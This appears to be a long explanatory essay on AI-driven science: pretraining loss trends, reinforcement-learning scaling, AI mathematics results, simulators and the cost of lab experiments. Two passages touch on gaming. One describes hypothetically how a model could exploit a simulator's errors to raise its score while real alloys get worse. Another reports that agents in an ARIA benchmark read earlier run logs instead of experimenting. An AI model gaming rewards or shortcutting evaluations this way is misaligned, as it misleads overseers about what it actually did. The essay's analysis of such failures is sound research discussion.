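In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence that bears on both claims. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the pretraining losses of the company's models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the progress to track. Anthropic replied with its own figures twelve days later.

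OpenAI measured the models' loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that they had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the results for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.904. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 in November 2026, and a model that OpenAI had not released reached 0.732. Since loss is an average of −log *p*, GPT-4o gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

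The test loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The two companies' losses are not comparable, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden steepening of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. Anthropic's separate figures are also evidence that the steepening is real, because its loss fell by about 0.018 a year up to February 2025 and at a rate of about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026.

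If a shortage of text had halted pretraining, these curves would have flattened, so the strong version of the first claim, that text has already run out and pretraining is finished, looks wrong. Better training methods may still be hiding a shortage, because they lower the constants A and B in the scaling law, and loss can then keep falling without new text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training compute, which would help separate better methods from larger runs. OpenAI's curve also covers only code, which models can generate and test more easily than most other text.

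### What lower loss implies for new science

Lower loss often comes with greater ability, but not reliably. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives the scores alongside the losses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
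| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 was worse than GPT-4.5 at predicting text but scored 12 points higher, and the two Claude models differ by more than 10 points despite having the same loss. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning, which the loss does not capture. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A developer short of text can therefore still improve its models without lowering their pretraining loss.

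Falling loss does seem to have helped with new results in mathematics. According to 虎嗅网's report on Pachocki's article, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when, at a loss of about 0.76, they began solving them one after another. The models didn't need text containing the solutions because they had become good enough, with help from reinforcement learning, at using what they had learned to work out something new. Pachocki thinks another jump in ability could come at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though nobody knows what it would bring.

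The same may not happen in the laboratory sciences, because some of the necessary facts may be missing from the text. A proof follows from axioms and earlier theorems, which are all in the text. But the temperature at which a new alloy fails may not follow from anything written down, or may follow only through calculations too large to carry out. Better models will still get more out of the existing literature, and could make discoveries by combining existing measurements that no one has put together. But a model could reach the lowest possible loss on the papers about the superconductor and its prediction could still be split 60 to 40.

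A more useful test for science than loss on code would be how well models predict the numerical results of papers published after they were trained. A model that did well would have learned something about the materials as well as about how scientists write. But the test would underrepresent failed experiments, because papers mostly report the ones that worked.

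## Learning where a computer can check the answer

When the verifier in reinforcement learning is a computer program, each check costs almost nothing and needs no laboratory. Developers pay mainly to generate the attempts that the program checks.

### One training cycle

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 53,000 mathematics problems. In each cycle of their standard set-up, the training program drew 48 problems and the model wrote 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. An attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens, most of them reasoning. A checker then scored every attempt. The simplest scheme gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

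The program then subtracts the problem's average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, and the updated model starts the next cycle. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every difference is zero, and the model learns nothing from attempts that the developer has paid for.

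Writing the attempts takes most of the computing. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a small project to train reasoning models in Cantonese, reports its computing use in unusual detail. Its two models spent 81% and 87% of a typical training step writing attempts. In the first stage of training, all the checking took about 11 seconds over 150 steps. Reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), and failed runs used 775 more. The rest of the project's training, which started from existing models, used 327. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which writing attempts took between 70% and over 90% of the time.

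Adding chips speeds up this stage less than proportionally. A model writes its tokens one after another, and a batch is complete only when the longest attempt has finished. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that on one workload, about half of the chip time was spent waiting for the slowest attempts. Doubling the number of chips that generated attempts made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

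### How returns scale

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what extra reinforcement learning buys. They found that the share of held-out problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as compute C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the paper's best recipe, B was about 2, so a run with three times C_mid gets 90% of the possible gain and one with ten times C_mid gets 99%. To improve the results much further, the developer has to change the model, the problems or the method.

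The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The best recipe had a ceiling of 61%, but ceilings can change. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

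Later studies find the returns harder to forecast outside mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 training steps. With nearly twice the compute, a run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a run trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), forecasts were accurate at 10 to 100 times the compute used for fitting. But no single law held throughout training in the survival game Craftax, and the paper argues that not every task has one.

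The early stages of reinforcement learning were cheap. According to Khatri and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero this way, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. At $2 an hour, that is $200,000. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that reinforcement learning could not stay this cheap. From OpenAI's charts for its o1 and o3 models, Ord estimates that raising the score on a hard mathematics test from 20% to 80% takes either 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning or 100 times as much compute to answer each question. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only 9% to total training compute when it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, but multiplies the total by 5.5 when the two start out equal.

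Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap scaling was nearly over and that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. His arithmetic is sound, but the second conclusion now looks wrong. He assumed that pretraining had stalled, but pretraining losses fell faster in 2026 than before. Most Claude models of that year also used less than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, so their gains cannot have come from thousandfold increases in compute. Ord's slope relating performance to compute describes the methods of 2024 and 2025, which have since improved.

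Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this using chess, because small models can learn it and a computer can check every move. Models pretrained on more games started reinforcement learning from a higher level and then improved faster. As the total budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model trained on mathematical text also improved faster after longer pretraining.

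### How much one attempt can teach

Toby Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have both argued that reinforcement learning is inefficient for a more basic reason. A pass/fail score answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. It carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If a model already fails almost every time, another failure reveals very little. Patel, in *bits per sample*, gives the general formula, where *p* is the chance of success:

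H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At a success rate of 1%, this comes to 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits. The table assumes that each attempt takes 20,000 tokens.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 250,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.8 million |

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that pretraining supplies about 3 bits of information per token for most of a run. By that estimate, reinforcement learning at a 1% success rate yields roughly 1/750,000 as much information per token. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, a whole cycle generates up to 11 million tokens but yields at most 768 bits, about as much as 96 characters of plain text.

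This kind of training works least well on hard problems, which matter most for going beyond experts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that 16 attempts will all fail, and the model then learns nothing from the problem. With 512 attempts, the chance that all fail drops below 1%, but a single problem then takes about 10 million tokens. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide such a computing budget. As the budget grew, making more attempts per problem improved results up to a point, and on hard problems the extra attempts were essential for finding rare successes.

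### Getting more from each attempt

Developers can get more information from each attempt by giving partial credit. A program that must pass ten tests can score anywhere from 0 to 10, which carries up to 3.5 bits. Ord accepts this but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. A second model can also mark each step of the reasoning, although *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that running it also uses compute. The second model can also be wrong, so a developer may get more information from a less trustworthy verifier.

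Another remedy is to make the tasks harder as the model improves, so that it succeeds about half the time. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, did this by playing against itself, since an equal opponent wins about half the games. Patel cites its move 37 as a strategy that the program discovered through reinforcement learning. Scientific problems have no such opponent, so someone has to supply tasks of the right difficulty. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling on their model's performance by permanently dropping every problem that it already solved at least 90% of the time, which also means that a model uses up its problems as it improves.

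Replacing training problems can cost more than the computing. Humanity's Last Exam paid an average of $200 a question in prizes. At that rate, 53,000 problems would cost about $11 million, more than 50 times the estimated cost of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Most training problems need not be so hard, and many already exist in textbooks and contests. In the podcast that 机器之心 recounts, the host, Brendan Foody, noted that the code-sharing site GitHub also has many programs with tests, while most sciences have nothing comparable. A proof checker lowers the cost further because it needs no answer key, so any precisely stated unproved theorem can serve as a training task.

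Some bits may also be more useful than others. Much of the information in pretraining text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, whereas a verdict on a proof relates directly to the ability the developer wants. Patel adds that text seldom records how people notice and correct their mistakes, a skill that a model can learn by making attempts. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on how much a model can learn from scores, but it does not measure how useful that learning is.

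Reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, but not dependably. In some cases it may only make the model more reliable at what it could already do. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested this by giving models 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after training. On many mathematics tests, the trained model did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. In the chess study, training on hard puzzles led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

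Ord also suspects that training on answers a computer can check teaches narrow skills. The experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues partly support this, since training on mathematics improved performance in some other subjects and harmed it in others. If skills transfer poorly, developers will have to pay for separate tasks and verifiers in each science.

Even with these inefficiencies, progress sped up when developers turned to this kind of training. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress and found a clear acceleration in three. A split between older models and reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, best explained the acceleration. Reasoning models started with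 a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the speedup, because developers also began letting models think for longer. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

### Mathematics as the test case

Mathematics shows how far AI can get without a laboratory. Its best verifier is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean eases a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can check every result. Researchers give AxiomProver, a system made by the company Axiom, a problem in ordinary language. The system translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate program checks every step. AxiomProver has sometimes solved an open research problem in about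 24 hours without help, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended problem, but reading a statement is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with Lean proofs for many of them, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tackled roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute.

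Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) broke down the results in *On mass-produced math*. Of the 372 problems, the model had fully solved 63% and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Only 78 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim by giving one case where it fails. Most of the rest needed a general argument, so the model was not merely searching through cases quickly.

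Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the compute cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, not counting failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 problems cost that much, the total was $0.4 million to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Failed attempts may have run longer than successful ones, which would raise the figure. An earlier set of ten results looked cheaper. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find all the solutions cost roughly $2,000, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) read this as the cost per problem and noted that OpenAI had not reported how many problems it had tried without success.

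Some problems need far more computing time. For a proof connected with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, OpenAI ran more than 10,000 copies of a model for about 88 hours, according to 机器之心. That is about 880,000 hours in total across the copies, compared with about three for a typical result in October. All these figures cover only the use of a finished model. The research and training that produced it cost vastly more, but OpenAI can spread that expense over its customers and every later result.

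The number of results is a poor measure of their importance. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) judged that mathematical discovery had probably sped up but was hard to measure, and suggested tracking established lists of open problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest, and at least three of the results are at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. AI can therefore go well beyond expert level without new measurements of the world, at least in a field with an exact verifier.

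### Simulators are fast but can be wrong

A simulator can score thousands of designs while a laboratory prepares one, and it can test designs that would be dangerous or expensive to build. But its scores are only as accurate as the physics programmed into it. Physicists have exact equations for how electrons behave in a solid, but solving them for more than a few atoms takes too much computing, so simulators rely on approximations.

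Searching for the highest score tends to select for errors in those approximations. Suppose the true strengths of a million candidate alloys vary about as much as the simulator's random errors. The alloy with the best score will appear about 6.9 standard deviations stronger than average, but its true advantage will average only 3.4. Testing more candidates raises both figures, but error still accounts for half of the apparent advantage.

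Reinforcement learning can make this worse because a simulator often repeats the same mistake. For example, a simulator might treat metal as a perfect crystal, although real metal consists of many small grains and cracks often start where the grains meet. A model trained on this simulator gets the same reward for making an alloy stronger as for moving the weakness to the grain boundaries, where the simulator cannot detect it. Once real improvements are hard to find, exploiting this error may be the easiest way to raise the score. More training then improves the alloys' simulated results while making their real performance worse. Developers can reduce the risk by using several simulators with different weaknesses or by making and testing some of the alloys, but both add to the cost.

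A model can also exploit the software around a simulation. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds built by the British research funder ARIA, each with about five invented scientific laws. AI agents had to work out the laws by running simulated experiments. When logs from earlier runs were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of experimenting, so the team had to seal off each run.

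The simulator can't be wrong about these worlds, because its rules are their laws. The worlds can therefore test, and perhaps teach, a scientist's methods, even though they contain no facts about nature. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three. A model that learned to design good experiments in many such worlds might later need fewer real experiments, though nobody has yet shown how well the skill would carry over.

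### Which sciences have cheap verifiers

Even within a single science, a computer can often check some claims and not others.

| Field | What a computer can check | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the theorem is interesting |
| Software and algorithms | Test results, speed and sometimes a full proof | Whether the tests cover what users need |
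| Codebreaking | Whether an attack recovers the secret | Whether a cipher that resists it is safe |
| Theoretical physics | Derivations and the fit with existing data | Whether nature obeys the theory |
| Chemistry and materials | Approximate properties of a proposed structure | Whether anyone can make it and how it behaves in use |
| Biology and medicine | Some molecular shapes and interactions | Effects on cells, animals and patients |

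Some discoveries are expensive even when checking them is cheap. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens when it used Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography. But in a field where a computer can check the answer, a developer can pay for confirmed results without waiting for anyone to build equipment.

Asking people which answer they prefer cannot replace a missing verifier. Liam Fedus, who trained models this way at OpenAI, says the resulting scores mostly capture style and intent and do not reflect whether an answer is correct. Materials science has established simulators for many substances, and Fedus's company uses them to narrow down the candidates. The company still has to make a material to find out whether it superconducts at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, or heat an alloy to see if it cracks.

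## Learning where only an experiment can check the answer

Checking an answer with a physical experiment costs much more than checking it with a computer program. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in biomedicine as slow, costly and only partly informative. A developer who trains AI on experiments therefore has to weigh the cost of computing against the cost of laboratory work.

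### Splitting a budget between computing and experiments

The total cost is

(price of compute × compute) + (price per experiment × number of experiments).

Suppose that error falls as a power law in each input, as pretraining loss does with parameters and text:

error = E + a/C^α + b/n^β

C is the amount of compute and n is the number of experiments. The term a/C^α is the error from too little compute, and b/n^β is the error from too few experiments. E is the error that remains however much the developer spends, for example because the instruments are imprecise. The other letters are constants that researchers would have to measure for each kind of data.

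The developer should put each dollar where it cuts error most. Raising compute by 1% adds 1% to the compute bill and cuts the compute error by about α%. Raising the number of experiments by 1% adds 1% to the laboratory bill and cuts the experimental error by about β%. Returns diminish on both sides, so a developer who keeps buying the better bargain eventually reaches a point where the last dollar cuts error equally on each. At that point,

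(spending on compute) ÷ (spending on experiments) = (α × compute error) ÷ (β × experimental error).

If the exponents are equal, the money should be divided in the same proportion as the remaining errors.

For example, suppose a developer has spent $20 million on compute and $10 million on experiments. Both exponents are 0.3, and the remaining errors are 0.04 from compute and 0.08 from experiments. Another $200,000 would buy either 1% more compute, which cuts error by 0.00012, or 2% more experiments, which cuts it by 0.00048, four times as much. If the developer had followed the rule from the start, it would have spent about $12 million on compute and $18 million on experiments, and total error would be 0.114 instead of 0.120. That gain is small, so a developer unsure of the exponents loses little by getting the split moderately wrong.

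When experiments become more expensive, the developer should buy fewer of them but spend a larger share of the budget on them. If both exponents are 0.3 and the price of an experiment rises tenfold, the developer should spend 1.7 times as much on experiments relative to compute, which buys about a sixth as many experiments per unit of compute.

In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) extend this model to include repeated training on the same data and overfitting, where a model too large for its data memorises the examples and gets worse at predicting new ones. One calculation holds the total budget fixed and raises the price of data relative to compute a thousandfold, roughly the step from web text to expert labels or simulations. The best share of the budget to spend on data rises from 12% to 86%, though this buys less than a hundredth as many examples. The best model shrinks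 to about a twentieth of the size and trains on its data 1,250 times instead of about three, and its loss rises from 2.14 to 2.66. Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

Data a developer already owns usually lowers the cost without changing the best plan. A company that inherits 100,000 results worth $100 each saves $10 million, which is half the cost of a $20 million programme but only 0.1% of a $10 billion one.

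Some projects already use nearly all their computing time to produce training data. *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes training a model to predict the forces between potassium atoms, with quantum calculations supplying the correct answers. Those calculations took about 95% of the total computing time.

### Three halvings for $10 billion

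In another invented example, a developer has 100,000 experimental results that cost $100 each, and β is 0.3. Halving the experimental error takes 2^(1/0.3) times as many experiments, or about 10 times. The table gives totals from the beginning and assumes that one laboratory can run 10,000 experiments a week, or 520,000 a year.

| Experimental error | Experiments | Cost | Laboratories needed to finish in a year |
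|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 100,000 | $10 million | 1 |
| One half | 1 million | $100 million | about 2 |
| One quarter | 10 million | $1 billion | about 20 |
| One eighth | 100 million | $10 billion | about 200 |

In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion, so a leading AI company could in principle pay for the third halving. A fourth would cost about $100 billion. Finding enough laboratories may be harder, because a single laboratory would need nearly 200 years for the third halving, and a developer cannot rent 200 laboratories at short notice as it can rent chips.

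Both the price and the exponent in this example are guesses. The next table shows the cost of cutting the experimental error to one eighth under other assumptions, again starting from 100,000 results.

| Exponent | Increase in experiments | Cost at $10 each | Cost at $100 each | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64× | $64 million | $640 million | $6.4 billion |
| 0.4 | 181× | $180 million | $1.8 billion | $18 billion |
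| 0.3 | 1,024× | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.2 | 32,768× | $33 billion | $330 billion | $3.3 trillion |

A tenfold change in the price of experiments changes the bill tenfold. Lowering the exponent from 0.3 to 0.2 multiplies the bill by 32, and the work would then occupy about 6,300 laboratories for a year. The exponent matters more than the price here only because the developer wants three halvings. For a single halving, the same drop in the exponent raises the bill 3.2 times, which a tenfold price cut would more than offset. Cheaper experiments are therefore most valuable to a developer who needs a modest improvement, since the feasibility of a very large one depends almost entirely on the exponent.

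### Prices and waiting times

The $100 in the example is close to a real price. Adaptyv Bio tests proteins that its customers design, and a demonstration page for its ordering system lists a binding test at $99 per protein plus $17.49 for materials. GenScript advertises a similar service on its page *Meet the AIDD Agent*, with results in as little as four days, or 7 to 10 days for a fuller set of tests.

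Quantum calculations, which chemists often use in place of experiments, are much cheaper. In *Autonomous thermodynamically informed database generation for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025), a study of magnesium, one calculation took 13.5 CPU-hours for 8 atoms and 70 for 16 atoms, so doubling the number of atoms raised the computing time about fivefold. A CPU-hour is one processor core working for an hour, and the table assumes it costs 5 cents. Large collections of calculations are still expensive. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million calculations that used billions of CPU-hours. At 5 cents each, two billion CPU-hours would cost $100 million.

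Custom-made genes are expensive by the standards of molecular biology. A draft university price list from GenScript lists genes of 8,000 to 15,000 base pairs at $0.45 per base pair. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives rough waiting times for slower kinds of experiment.

| Check | Price | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum calculation, 8 to 16 atoms | about $0.70 to $3.50 | 13.5 to 70 hours on one core | *Autonomous thermodynamically informed database generation for machine-learned interatomic potentials* |
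| Protein binding test | about $116 | from 4 days | Adaptyv Bio (price), GenScript (wait) |
| Synthetic gene, 8,000 base pairs | $3,600 | from 23 days | GenScript |
| Chemical reaction or cell culture | no standard price | sometimes days or weeks | Amodei |
| Animal experiment | no standard price | months or more | Amodei |
| Experiment on people | no standard price | often years, sometimes decades | Amodei |

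The cost of making a new material and working out its crystal structure depends heavily on the sample, because a compound may form good crystals overnight or never. The cost of a clinical trial depends mainly on the number of patients. If each patient costs $20,000 to recruit, treat and monitor, a trial with 1,000 patients costs $20 million and may answer only one question.

At these prices, 100 million checks would cost $350 million if each were a 16-atom quantum calculation, about $12 billion if each were a binding test, and $360 billion if each required a long gene. A buyer ordering on that scale would pay less than list price, and automation may lower prices further. But capacity would still be a problem. GenScript advertises up to 4,000 tests a day, and at that rate 100 million tests would take 68 years.

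### What a dollar of experiments teaches

The price of an experiment understates the cost of learning from it, because some experiments fail and others return the wrong answer. In *On Biological Data Generation 2/n*, an essay on the economics of measurement, Koeris suggests dividing the total cost by the number of observations that can answer the question. The total includes calibration, quality control, repeats, analysis and failed experiments as well as the test itself. Suppose one test costs $10 per sample and answers the question 5% of the time, while another costs $60 and answers it 60% of the time. Each useful observation then costs $200 with the cheaper test and $100 with the more expensive one.

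A test can also fail to answer the question no matter how often the laboratory repeats it. For example, a drug may kill some cells in a dish while the rest recover. Many standard tests mix the cells together and measure the average, so they cannot show what set the dying cells apart. Following individual cells under a microscope measures far fewer molecules but shows when each cell dies. Koeris also gives a case where measuring less was the better choice. The L1000 test reads the activity of only 978 genes and estimates much of the rest by computer, which made it cheap enough to produce about 1.3 million profiles of cells under different treatments.

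In biology, the number of experiments grows quickly because results depend on many conditions. Testing 100 drugs on 5 cell types, at 4 doses, 5 time points and 3 temperatures, with 3 repeats of each, takes 90,000 measurements. At $100 each, these would cost $9 million and cover only a small part of pharmacology.

Noise raises the cost of information. Suppose that a compound has an even chance of working and a test costs $100. A perfect test supplies one bit of information, so a bit costs $100. A test that is wrong 10% of the time supplies only 0.53 bits, so a bit costs $188. If the test is wrong 30% of the time, a bit costs about $840. Repeating the test helps, but slowly, because halving the random error in an average takes four times as many measurements. Repetition does not reduce a consistent error, such as one caused by a furnace that always runs 5 degrees too hot.

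Small effects are expensive to detect for the same reason. A drug with half the benefit needs a trial with about four times as many patients to show that it works. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to the need to evaluate drugs that barely work.

*Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes a standard score for automated chemistry laboratories:

return on experiment = ΔI ÷ C

ΔI is the reduction in the model's uncertainty about results it has not yet seen, and C is the cost in money, time, materials and computing. Useful failures count towards the score. If a model gives a reaction a 50% chance of working and it fails, the laboratory has learned as much as it would have from a success, even though its best yield so far has not improved. A contaminated sample costs just as much, but the laboratory learns nothing from it. The score works only if the model's confidence is accurate,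 meaning that about 70% of the reactions it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed. Otherwise, a model that was only becoming overconfident would appear to be learning.

Delay limits how often a model can use one result to choose the next experiment. It can complete about 91 rounds a year if each test takes four days, but only 15 if each round waits 23 days for a gene order. Waiting can also cost money if chips sit idle. At $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 idle chips cost $3.4 million a week, as much as 34,000 experiments at $100 each. Developers can avoid most of that cost by giving the chips other work, though the project still has to wait.

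### Could better reasoning replace experiments?

A better scientist needs fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion, so smarter AI might reduce laboratory costs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much extra intelligence would help with a task if nothing else changed. He argues that these returns are small when something else the task requires is scarce. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better without a bigger accelerator.

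Amodei expects the returns to be high in biology. He argues that much of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells. The same few researchers tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

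These examples show that scientists overlook things, but they are weak evidence for a factor of ten. A researcher who makes several discoveries may have had better equipment as well as better ideas. Famous successes also leave out the ideas that seemed just as promising and failed in the laboratory, and the dispute is about the cost of sorting good ideas from bad. Amodei also has a financial interest in AI, since he runs a company that sells it.

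Others think Amodei overestimates how much laboratory work will limit AI. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response on the forum LessWrong, questions how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around the limits he lists. Amodei partly agrees, and expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, for example by developing cell tests that replace animal experiments.

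In the cost model, the benefit of reasoning can be modest or very large. If an AI model chooses its experiments so well that each is worth ten ordinary ones, the effect is the same as a tenfold price cut, which pays for one more halving of the error when the exponent is 0.3. If better choices raise the exponent, the savings grow with every halving. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 would cut the cost of three halvings from $10 billion to $1.8 billion.

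Good reasoning about what to test can sometimes reduce error faster than any power law. Suppose an alloy turns brittle below some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a developer wants to find that temperature to within one degree. Testing at every degree takes about 1,000 measurements. Testing at 500 degrees, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and so on, takes only 10. But these 10 tests must run one after another. If each takes a week, the developer waits ten weeks, instead of the one week it would take to run all 1,000 tests at once.

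The shortcut works because a single threshold explains all the results. It would not help identify which of 1,000 unrelated compounds are poisonous, because knowing the result for one is little help in predicting the next. Reasoning can therefore replace experiments only to the extent that a field's results follow underlying patterns and AI can find them, and a model's exam score is not enough to determine that extent.

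### Estimates of the elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If reasoning becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, an organisation that minimises its costs will use about σ% more reasoning per experiment. If σ is zero, the organisation will use the two in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, whatever their relative price.

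A common formula for the output of research is

output = (½R^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where R is the amount of reasoning and X the number of experiments, both measured relative to today. If σ is exactly 1, output is the square root of R × X. The equal weights of one half are an assumption. The table shows what happens to output when reasoning grows and the number of experiments stays the same.

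| Elasticity σ | 10× the reasoning | 1,000× the reasoning | Unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.75 | 2.5× | 6.0× | 8× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 270× | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between reasoning and experiments is below 1, the supply of experiments caps output, however good or cheap reasoning becomes, but above 1 there is no cap. With ten times the reasoning, output differs little between the rows of the table, so early experience with AI in laboratories may not show which row applies.

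The cost model in this section limits how far compute can substitute for experiments, because even unlimited compute would leave the experimental error b/n^β. When both exponents equal β, the elasticity of substitution between compute and experiments is 1/(1 + β), or 0.77 for an exponent of 0.3. If reasoning can fully replace experiments, the model is wrong and its $10 billion cost estimate doesn't hold.

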